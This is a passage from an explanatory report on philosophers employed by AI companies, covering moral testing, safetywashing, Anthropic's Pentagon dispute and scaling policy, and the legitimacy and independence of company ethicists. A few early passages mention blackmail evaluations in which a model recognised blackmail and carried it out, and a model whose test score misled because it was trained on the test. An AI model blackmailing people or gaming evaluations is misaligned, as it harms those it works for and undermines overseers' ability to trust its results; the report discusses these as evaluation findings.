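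To address imitation, they propose using cases that a model is unlikely to have seen and in which superficial matching leads to errors. One example is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that reacts to the resemblance to incest will condemn the arrangement for the wrong reason, while a competent one will base its answer on considerations such as consent and the child's interests. A tester can also change a morally irrelevant detail, such as the labels on the options, and see whether the answer changes.

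This philosophical work is useful because an engineer could easily write a moral test without noticing that it rewards imitation. But its publication in a leading journal doesn't show that Google uses it to decide which models to release. A competent model can also still behave badly, like the one that recognised blackmail and went ahead with it.

Badly designed safety tests can do harm by giving false reassurance. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of many language models a single capability score, then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including a well-known test of everyday moral judgement. A company could therefore present an ordinary increase in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

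A new model might score 80% on a moral test where the old one scored 60%. If models of the new one's general ability typically score 79%, only one of the twenty points could reflect special effort on ethics. Ren and colleagues recommended tests on which more capable models don't automatically do better. One test they examined, in which models play text adventures that reward unethical behaviour, already met this standard.

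The blackmail tests also seem to pass Ren's check, since Claude Opus 4 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and also more prone to this kind of misconduct. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a test can also mislead when a company trains a model on it, because an excellent score is then little evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Ren's check would not have caught this. Testers need situations that the training team has never seen, and philosophers are probably well suited to inventing them, since devising awkward cases is a large part of their work.

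### How good behaviour can add to the danger

Critics argue that even if philosophers improve a model, the improvement helps the company sell it and speeds up the race between AI companies. In a well-known precedent, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI safety, developed a way in 2017 to train systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs was better. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, replied in 2023 that simpler methods would have made the models nearly as useful, so the safety work had not sped up the race by much. He may be right, but there is no way to test what would have happened without the technique.

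Claude's character is part of its commercial appeal. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had worked hard to present Claude as the safer choice for businesses, partly because of its constitutional approach. Businesses wanted to automate coding and research without risking their operations, and a model that might blackmail an executive would be hard to sell to them.

A more trustworthy model can cause more harm in total. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 1,000, and customers give it a million tasks a month, so there are 1,000 incidents. Better training cuts the rate to one in 10,000, but customers then trust the model enough to give it 20 million tasks, so there are 2,000 incidents. Whether this is worse overall depends on what would have happened to the extra 19 million tasks. If customers would have given them to a competitor's model that still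 fails once in 1,000, there would have been 20,000 incidents across the two models, so the better training prevented 18,000. If people would have done the work safely themselves, the training caused 1,000 more.

The objection applies to some of the philosophers' recommendations more than others. Telling users things they would rather not hear may drive customers away, so Gabriel's work on flattery probably speeds up the race less than work that makes an agent dependable. Competitors also benefit when a company publishes the research. If another developer copies the advice conversations, its models may become both safer and easier to sell. The size of both effects depends on things nobody has measured, including how much customers care about safety when they choose a model.

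### The Pentagon dispute

So far the philosophers' interests and the company's have mostly coincided. Helen King, who sets Google DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, compares the work to making knives, according to The Next Web. A maker can't control how people use a knife but can cover the blade and warn users. The comparison leaves out that a maker can also refuse to sell to a customer, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2026.

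Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the US Department of Defense. It was willing to do military work, but it wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose, and in late February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused that demand. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

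Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had made them under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

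Carlsmith had been wary of relying on Anthropic to act well when doing so would severely damage its business. In this case Anthropic acted on a stated principle at considerable risk to its business, which is evidence in its favour. The test is imperfect because the refusal also won the company admirers, and Claude went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days. The effect on safety is even less clear. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, and later from Google, so the refusal may have affected which company's model the military used more than how the military used it.

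There is no public record of a company philosopher taking part in the refusal, which Amodei announced and defended. The two limits restricted what a customer may do, and a company can set such limits without a philosopher and enforce them without a constitution. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models for general use and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, so it may not have governed every model the military used.

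The constitution came up in the dispute in March, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained on television that Anthropic had used it to build its own policy preferences into Claude. His complaint shows that an opponent saw the philosophers' work as a threat, but he offered no evidence that it had affected a military task. It also suggests that a company can lose customers, as well as win them, because of its work on a model's character.

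### The change to the scaling policy

In the same week as the refusal, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The commitment had been part of its responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, until a new version replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would consider delaying development if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

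Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. His argument is serious, and many people at the company had presumably believed it for years. But the old policy was valuable because Anthropic had stated in it what it would do under pressure to continue, and the company removed the promise as that pressure grew. A promise to stop only while in the lead also gives each company a reason to think that another company should be the one to stop.

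Two decisions are too few to establish that Anthropic keeps its principles when it would lose a contract but drops them when it could fall behind its competitors. The decisions also differ in other ways. An autonomous weapon is easier to recognise than the point at which safeguards become inadequate, and a company can refuse a customer without its rivals' cooperation.

The philosophers' part in this decision is also undocumented. Holden Karnofsky defended the new policy at length. The constitution's acknowledgements list him and Kaplan as significant contributors, but neither is a philosopher. Carlsmith, who had joined the company about three months earlier, had written that a time might come when it should drop out of the race on its own.

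Agreement between a philosopher and a company would not show influence, since the company may have hired the philosopher for holding that view. The strongest evidence of influence would be managers reversing a decision that would have earned the company money, after a philosopher objected and for the reasons the philosopher gave. A dated memo and the plans from before and after it would be enough to show this. For the Pentagon contract, the evidence could be a note from Askell or Carlsmith proposing the two limits before Anthropic adopted them. For the scaling policy, it could be an earlier draft with weaker promises that one of them had persuaded the company to strengthen. A philosopher who argued against the change and lost would leave no public trace either, so outsiders can't infer from the silence that the philosophers agreed.

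## Who gave company philosophers the authority to choose an AI's values

If a company philosopher won an argument with management and the model became safer as a result, people outside the company could still complain that nobody had given the philosopher the right to decide for them. Their complaint would be about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind or affect other people.

### Good values that nobody agreed to

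Legitimacy differs from both correctness and expertise. Someone who has studied the ethics of dying for thirty years might write the rules for how a chatbot should answer a terminally ill user who asks about assisted suicide. Even if nearly everyone agrees twenty years later that the rules were wise, no patient, doctor or voter will have had a say in them. Legitimate decisions can also be wrong, as when an elected parliament passes a foolish law.

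Claude's constitution is open to the same complaint even if its contents are good. The Prindle Institute quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent" and asks who but the morally bankrupt would object. Probably very few people would, but those who want a wise assistant may still disagree about whether it would help a teenager hide a loss of faith from religious parents. Agreeing with the general aim does not mean agreeing to the company's interpretation of it.

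The democratic objection to company philosophers has five premises:

1. The values of a widely used model affect a very large number of people.
2. Those people reasonably disagree about what the values should be.
3. A private employer appointed the person who writes them.
4. Nobody affected can remove that person.
5. Nobody should have this kind of power over people who reasonably disagree unless those people have authorised it or can hold the powerful person to account.

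The first four premises don't establish the conclusion without the fifth. A newspaper editor also reaches millions of people who disagree with one another, is appointed by a proprietor and can't be sacked by readers, yet hardly anyone thinks editors should be elected. The strength of the fifth premise depends on how much power the technology has. Gabriel (2020) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that legitimacy may not be a concern for weaker forms of AI, but that systems making decisions on a national or international scale may need public endorsement. A chatbot that recommends novels resembles the editor. An AI agent that decides which benefit claims to investigate is more like a public official, so the fifth premise becomes more convincing as people hand over more decisions to AI.

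The third premise is true but suggests that philosophers have more power than they do. Amanda Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution, but Anthropic's leaders decide whether to train Claude on it. Without philosophers, the company's managers and engineers would choose the values, and nobody elected them either. The objection is therefore mainly to the company's power, and it gives no reason to prefer a company without philosophers.

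The fourth premise needs a qualification, because a legislature could overrule the author by passing a law. But few laws cover how a chatbot should handle moral disagreement, so in practice this control is weak.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic claims the final say on matters of safety. It bases this claim on current laws and norms, which make the company responsible for Claude's training and oversight, and not on any special wisdom. This is a sensible reason for Claude to accept the company's oversight, but a weaker one for the public to accept the company's values. The law also makes a carmaker responsible for its cars, and that does not imply that anyone has consented to their design.

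### Whether philosophers are moral experts

Defenders could argue that company philosophers get their authority from expertise, as engineers who set safety standards for bridges seem to. This argument depends on whether moral expertise exists.

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers denied that training in philosophy gave them moral expertise. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgements express attitudes and cannot be true or false, so he considered it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue.

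Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) is the best-known reply. Singer argues that caring about doing right is not enough, because values conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, honesty suggests telling him, while charity might suggest giving the money to famine relief. Resolving such conflicts takes work. To decide whether to eat meat, you need facts about animal suffering, farming methods, human health and the world's food supply. You must then work out which facts matter, combine them with a moral view and guard against bias from liking meat. Singer argues that someone who knows the concepts and arguments, and has time for this work, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than others.

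In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) says that much of his work consists of showing that common beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who fail to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. Singer thinks attempts to reconcile these beliefs fail, but he accepts that someone could restore consistency by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown. So even by Singer's account, skill at finding inconsistencies doesn't settle which belief to give up.

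David Archard made the case against moral experts in a 2011 Bioethics article, "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts". He rejects four popular arguments for scepticism: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can identify the experts, that there can be no expertise without objective truth, and that ordinary people ignore experts' advice. He argues instead that moral philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people know and live by. Philosophers may be the only people who can develop these rules into a full set of judgements, which would give them some limited expertise. But Archard argues that the values of autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want others to defer to it.

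Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects Archard's argument from common-sense morality. Singer would presumably reject it too, because he thinks philosophers can show common-sense morality to be incoherent and in need of change. If he is right, philosophers know something other people don't. Archard's point about democracy would still hold, just as a surgeon still needs a patient's consent even if the surgeon knows far better than the patient whether an operation is wise.

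Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, distinguishes content authority from governance authority. Experts have content authority if their saying something justifies people in believing it, as when a passenger trusts an engineer about a bridge. They have governance authority if people have reason to go along with their decisions because somebody has to decide. Dowding argues that ethics bodies have only governance authority. A government commission on embryo research gets its authority from the government that set it up, which can ignore its advice and remains responsible for the law. A hospital's ethics committee gets its authority from the hospital's rules and the law.

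On Dowding's account, a company philosopher has authority over a model because the company has delegated it. But voters can remove the government that gave the commission its authority, and they have no such power over a company. The account explains why Anthropic's engineers should follow Askell's text, but not why anyone outside the company should accept it.

Philosophers can still be useful without having the final say. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues that they can help people make more informed choices, even though people will still disagree about how to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. For example, a philosopher could set out three possible policies for how a chatbot handles assisted suicide, with the best objections to each, and someone else could choose between them.

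### Studies of how ethicists behave and judge

Researchers have tested whether professional ethicists behave better than other people. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review studies, most of them their own, that compare how often ethicists and other philosophers fell short of a plausible moral standard.

| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Library books missing or over a year late, among those off the shelf | 8.5% | 5.7% |
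| Did not reply to a student's email | 38% | 41% |
| Did not pay a conference fee | 26% | 24% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Gave less than 3% of income to charity, by their own account | 34% | 58% |
| All 17 measures combined | 20.8% | 21.1% |

The combined figures come from 8,477 observations of ethicists and 9,568 of other philosophers. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The library study compared ethics books with other philosophy books, so the borrowers may not all have been philosophers. Ethicists did better than other philosophers on charity, but no better than professors outside philosophy, 63% of whom reported giving at least 3%.

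*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views. For example, 60% of them thought that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other subjects. But they were no more likely than the others to live up to their views. Johannes Wagner and Philipp Schönegger later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, though ethicists did report eating less meat (Open Culture, *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?*, 2019).

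These studies are good evidence against the idea that philosophers deserve trust because they are especially virtuous, but weaker evidence against trusting their advice. A doctor who smokes can still be right about the dangers of smoking. The studies also measure mostly small matters. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they have not tested whether ethicists are better at resisting false ideology and authority, which would be better evidence of how a philosopher might respond to pressure from an employer.

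Other studies test judgement by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether philosophers' answers change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral puzzles affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, giving the philosophers several chances to do better.

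In one puzzle, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. A safe programme will save 200 of them, while a risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same outcomes described as deaths, so that 600 people die under the safe programme. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when they read about deaths, and 32% did when they read about people being saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' shift was slightly larger, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

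Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect did no better. Asking philosophers to consider other ways of describing the case, and making them wait fifteen seconds before answering, did not help either. The shift would be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", but Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that experts would probably know that the puzzle means exact numbers.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a slightly better result for philosophers. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects of this kind. Overall, the wording affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But in one case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards one. Laypeople's judgments depended on whether the question mentioned the five he would save or the one he would kill, while this wording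 had no significant effect on the philosophers' judgments. In a discussion below the post, one of the two researchers conceded that the laypeople's result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Participants in these experiments gave quick answers to short puzzles. In the 2015 study, those not told to reflect typically took about 45 seconds over their first disease or disaster puzzle. The drafters of a constitution have months, colleagues who disagree with them and a model to test their wording on. There is also evidence that philosophers are better at arguments than at snap judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Singer's case depends mainly on this skill, so the experiments don't refute it. But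 they give a company good reason not to base a rule on one philosopher's intuition about a case, especially if the company has described the case in only one way.

### Gabriel's search for principles people could accept

Iason Gabriel was already working at DeepMind when he argued that nobody in his position should simply program their own moral theory into an AI. He doubted that any existing theory contains the whole truth about morality, since each either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. He added that even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Gabriel takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it the "fact of reasonable pluralism". He concluded that anyone who built a powerful AI around a single theory would be imposing it on people who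 reject it, which could become a form of domination.

Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their different moral beliefs. He describes three ways to look for them.

The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. His main example is human rights, which some people support on religious grounds and others because they promote welfare. He also considers a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But companies produced the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. The guidelines also used words such as "fairness" in different senses, so some of the apparent agreement may have been only verbal.

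The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might want people to keep some control over it. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, or even insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

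The third is to combine people's actual views, through voting and public discussion or by adding up their preferences. A well-known difficulty is that majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose three equally large groups of users consider how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion:

- The first group would most like it to give an opinion, then to set out both sides, then to decline.
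- The second would most like it to set out both sides, then to decline, then to give an opinion.
- The third would most like it to decline, then to give an opinion, then to set out both sides.

Two-thirds of voters would rather the AI give an opinion than present both sides, two-thirds would rather it present both sides than decline to answer, and two-thirds would rather it decline than give an opinion. If they vote on two options first and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

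Gabriel thinks that democratic processes can nevertheless confer legitimacy, because they show both that the principles are justified and that people have actually endorsed them. His other two approaches can be used without this endorsement. A philosopher can imagine what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance without consulting anyone. The result may be fairer than the philosopher's personal opinion, but nobody else has agreed to it. The same is true of an overlapping consensus that a philosopher infers from published documents.

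His argument also leaves the philosopher with some power that needs justification. Someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and a company doesn't have to accommodate a view it excludes as unreasonable. Gabriel also points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. An AI that followed public opinion in a slave-owning society would have defended slavery. The best argument for giving philosophers a substantial role may be that they can challenge a consensus, but when they do, they are least able to claim public support.

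### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 proposals.

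They then sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score about 0.74 and be included, because the cut-off was 0.723. If everyone in one group agreed but only 60% of the other did, it would score 0.60 and be left out, even though it would have slightly more support overall if the first group was twice as large as the second.

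*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than ordinary majority rule because it protects a minority large enough to form one of the groups, but it does little for a small minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group strongly opposed a rule and everyone else supported it, the rule would still score 0.90.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public emphasized objectivity and making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities more than Anthropic did. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked,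 the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

This is strong evidence that ordinary people can contribute to a constitution without making the model worse. Participants also disagreed less than one might expect from the democratic objection, since most statements got a clear majority for or against. But people who agree that an AI should be fair can still disagree about what is fair in a particular case. The researchers did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles.

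The researchers kept only statements that both groups liked, which removed the questions that divided the public most. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate. The researchers did publish their data, but the model had to handle the hardest questions without instructions from the participants.

The researchers kept control of every stage. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and decided which proposals to remove and how to reword the rest. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. One proposal they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. An AI agent with access to email can now report it, and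 whether it should is one of the most contested questions about its values.

Huang and colleagues are open about these choices and say they take seriously the responsibility of appealing to democratic legitimacy. They did not ask the public how Anthropic should be governed. In 2024 Anthropic itself chose one principle the public had proposed in the experiment, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

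In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for teams to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly a thousand teams applied. OpenAI said from the outset that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being. One team, led by Andrew Konya, had Americans help write rules for how an AI assistant should discuss medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each set of rules had the support of 75% to 81% of the people asked. The team estimated that a company could repeat the process in two weeks with more than 1,500 people for about $10,000, so cost is a poor reason not to consult anyone. When OpenAI later surveyed people in 19 countries about its own rules, it again kept the final say.

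### Asking religious leaders

When Anthropic consulted Christian leaders at a meeting in March 2026, it invited them for their knowledge and standing, not as a sample of the public. There is good reason to consult them because, as Gabriel notes, much of humanity would look to religion first for values, while secular philosophers often leave it out. Clergy also have long experience of comforting the grieving, which was one of the subjects of the meeting.

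But religious leaders can speak for other people only to a limited extent. Members of the same church often disagree about sexuality or assisted suicide, and Christians can't speak for Muslims, Hindus or atheists. Anthropic also chose the guests, and a company that wanted only agreeable advice could easily invite people who would not challenge it. Meghan Sullivan, the Notre Dame philosopher who attended, has criticized powerful corporate leaders, which suggests that Anthropic did not do so in her case. According to Michigan Public, she has had a mixed reception in Silicon Valley, where most developers were curious but some suggested it was "cute" to think virtue and justice could still be relevant.

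The guests could advise, but Anthropic still writes the constitution and decides how to train Claude. In every consultation described here, people outside the company contributed ideas and the company kept the final decision. Such consultation can make the values better informed, and perhaps fairer, but it adds much less legitimacy because the company can ignore any answer it dislikes.

### Three replies to the democratic objection

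Defenders of the companies can correctly reply that somebody has to set a model's default values. A model without deliberately chosen values would still pick up values from its training text, so it would not be neutral. A company also can't hold a public vote each time it notices a gap in the rules.

Someone has to choose an AI's values, but that doesn't give them unlimited authority. In many countries, a caretaker government runs things after an election until a new government is formed. People accept its authority because somebody has to govern, but by convention it avoids major new policies. A company could similarly treat its philosophers' choices as provisional, have them settle as little as possible, and let users adjust them. That would suit a chatbot's tone or its willingness to discuss religion. It would work less well for rules that protect other people, since a company can't let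 each user decide whether the model will help with a fraud.

A second reply is that publishing a constitution allows anyone to criticise it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a written set of principles is much easier for the public to understand and debate than the private choices of paid raters, on which the older training method relied. This is an improvement, and the philosophers who clearly explain the reasons for each rule deserve some of the credit. Publication makes accountability possible, but accountability also requires somebody with the power to demand a change, and a critic who finds a mistake in Claude's constitution can't make Anthropic correct it. Few users will read an 84-page document, and those who do can't see how the company weighed the objections it received.

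The third reply is that people who dislike a model's values can use another company's model. Sullivan makes a version of this point when she says people can choose which companies get their money and data, and that "there's power in the purse". Competition gives companies a reason to listen to customers, at least about faults customers can see, but it helps only if rivals offer different values.

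Some customers also have far more of this power than others. A business that spends $2 million a year on a model brings in as much as about 8,300 people paying $20 a month, so a company guided by sales will give more weight to the business than to any one of those people. Many of the people affected by a model are not its customers. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the applicants can't switch to a rival with a better idea of fairness, and they may not know which company's philosophers wrote the rules.

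## Independent scrutiny, disclosure and other safeguards

Job applicants who can't choose which model sorts their applications might have some protection if someone independent examined it first. But companies and critics use "independent" for very different arrangements. An ethicist who refuses a company's money may still need its data, and one with a secure job may still need permission to publish.

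### Five questions about independence

An ethicist's independence depends partly on who pays them, who sets their questions, who controls publication, who can dismiss them, and who grants them access to models and data. The table shows typical arrangements for six kinds of position, though contracts vary.

| Position | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who controls publication | Who can dismiss | Who grants access |
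|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company philosopher | The company | Managers, often with the philosopher | The company | The company | The company, often generously |
| Paid consultant | The company, by the job | The company | The company, under a contract | The company, by not calling again | The company, for that job |
| Company-appointed board | The company, if anyone | The company, sometimes the board | Depends on the board's charter | The company | The company |
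| University ethicist | The university, sometimes with outside grants | The ethicist | The ethicist and journal editors | The university, with difficulty after tenure | The company, if it wishes |
| Nonprofit such as Eleos AI | Donors | The nonprofit, by agreement with the company when it tests a model | The nonprofit, except for confidential material | The nonprofit's own board | The company, if it wishes |
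| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials | The institute, except for confidential material | The government | The company, unless a law requires access |

Anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model usually needs the company's consent, and may not get it again after publishing harsh findings. Eleos AI was able to assess Claude's welfare in 2025 because Anthropic invited it to, and Anthropic published a summary of the findings in its own system card. Kyle Fish, one of Eleos's founders, had already left to work on model welfare at Anthropic. The field is so small that assessors are often former colleagues of people at the companies they assess, though none of this shows that Eleos was lenient with Claude.

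A government institute doesn't need a company's money, but what it studies can change when ministers' priorities do. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which removed much of AI ethics from its agenda.

University ethicists formally have the most freedom, but their research still needs funding. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the London School of Economics has received $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures for a group that will mainly study the challenges of transformative AI. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the foundation's two founders, was an early investor in Anthropic. The group's philosophers may reach any conclusion they like, but a donor with a link to the industry helped decide that they would study this subject rather than, say,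 the surveillance of warehouse workers.

Ethicists with more access to a company usually have less freedom to publish what they find. Suppose a model has ten serious faults. A company philosopher finds eight, and the company allows publication of four. An outside ethicist finds only three but publishes them all. The insider tells the public about more faults and may also get some of the unpublished ones fixed. But if the outsider's three are a random selection from the ten, an average of 1.8 will be faults the insider didn't publish, so the public learns of 5.8 faults on average instead of four. Even badly informed outside critics are therefore still needed when a company employs its own philosophers.

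### Bioethicists on company payrolls

Medical ethicists had a similar argument a generation ago, when drug and biotechnology companies began hiring them as consultants and funding their university centres. *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) describes how Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, withdrew its annual gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center after a bioethics journal, the Hastings Center Report, published a special issue with several papers critical of how widely doctors prescribed antidepressants. Lilly, the centre's largest annual corporate donor, gave the issue as its reason.

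Some bioethicists found the episode encouraging because the editors had published the papers anyway. Others thought that ethicists who repeatedly have to choose between their scholarship and their funders will eventually choose the funders. Both groups had a point. The papers appeared because the editors controlled publication and Lilly controlled only the money. But a centre that got half its budget from one company might never commission such an issue.

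One contributor, the psychiatric researcher David Healy, was about to take a job at a mental health centre in Toronto. After he gave a lecture there that mentioned his worries about Prozac and suicide, the centre withdrew the offer. The centre had received a $1.5 million gift from Lilly, and companies supplied 52% of the funding for the programme Healy was to direct. Officials said that Lilly had nothing to do with the decision, and Elliott accepts that nobody can know. Because of the gift, the officials could not prove their claim even if it was true.

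Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton School, defended paid consultants by comparing them to auditors, whom companies also pay and who stay honest to protect their reputations. Elliott replied that another accountant can detect falsified accounts, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. Elliott was probably too generous to auditors. A few months later the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from advising Enron in 2000 than from auditing it.

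Elliott also looked at the boards that must approve research on human subjects. Some were businesses that charged about $1,200 to review a study. A drug company that disliked one board's decision could go to another, and members without a fixed term risked losing their places if they objected. Elliott conceded he had no evidence that these boards did worse than volunteer ones. In 2009 investigators working for the US Congress sent a proposal for a fictitious surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it, which would be enough for a company that can choose its own reviewer.

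Laurie Zoloth, another bioethicist, disagreed that payment was the main problem. In *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, Zoloth points out that hospitals pay ethicists too, and that "all money comes from somewhere". But a hospital usually gains little from the answer to one hard case, while a drug company may gain a great deal from an opinion that its trial is ethical. Zoloth's better argument is that consultants who work without pay still get access to power and secret knowledge, which help their careers, so refusing the fee does not make them independent. Zoloth advises consultants to work in groups, disclose their clients, and remember that they are responsible to society as well as to the company.

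Bioethicists also tried to write rules for this work. Two professional societies convened a task force but did not endorse its conclusions, which were published as *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002). According to Elliott, at least two of the ten authors, Arthur Caplan and Nancy Dubler, advised companies themselves. *Who will watch the watchers?* (2002), a commentary in the same issue, called the report's publication a "troubling moment" for the field. Including consultants made the task force better informed about where the pressure comes from, but outsiders had little reason to trust rules that consultants had helped to write for themselves.

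### Boards that can only advise

Technology companies have more often turned to advisory boards. Google's 2019 council had eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and lasted nine days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google then closed the council, saying it could not work as intended, so employees with no seat on it had more influence over its future than any of its members.

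In 2019 the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Smith paused the project.

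Axon's board members had time and information, and the company sometimes listened to them. But they could not stop the announcement, so their only strong remaining option was to resign publicly. They could do this only once, and it probably worked because so many of them left together. One philosopher resigning from a staff of ten would have less effect.

A company can give a board more power than this. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into a trust to fund an Oversight Board. The trust protects the members' pay, and their rulings on whether particular posts should stay up bind the company. But the board can only make recommendations about Meta's general policies, and in January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its rules on hate speech and fact-checking without following its usual procedure. A frontier developer could similarly let a board decide how its model answers one kind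 of question while keeping control of every decision about what to build.

Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This gives them much more power than people who can only write to the directors. But Anthropic chose the first trustees, and a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the arrangement.

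### The open letter to philosophy journals

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter about disclosure in philosophy journals. According to the extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, they ask all philosophy journals to make authors declare any potential conflict of interest that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. Financial conflicts include employment, consultancy, grants and investments. Non-financial ones include past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees.

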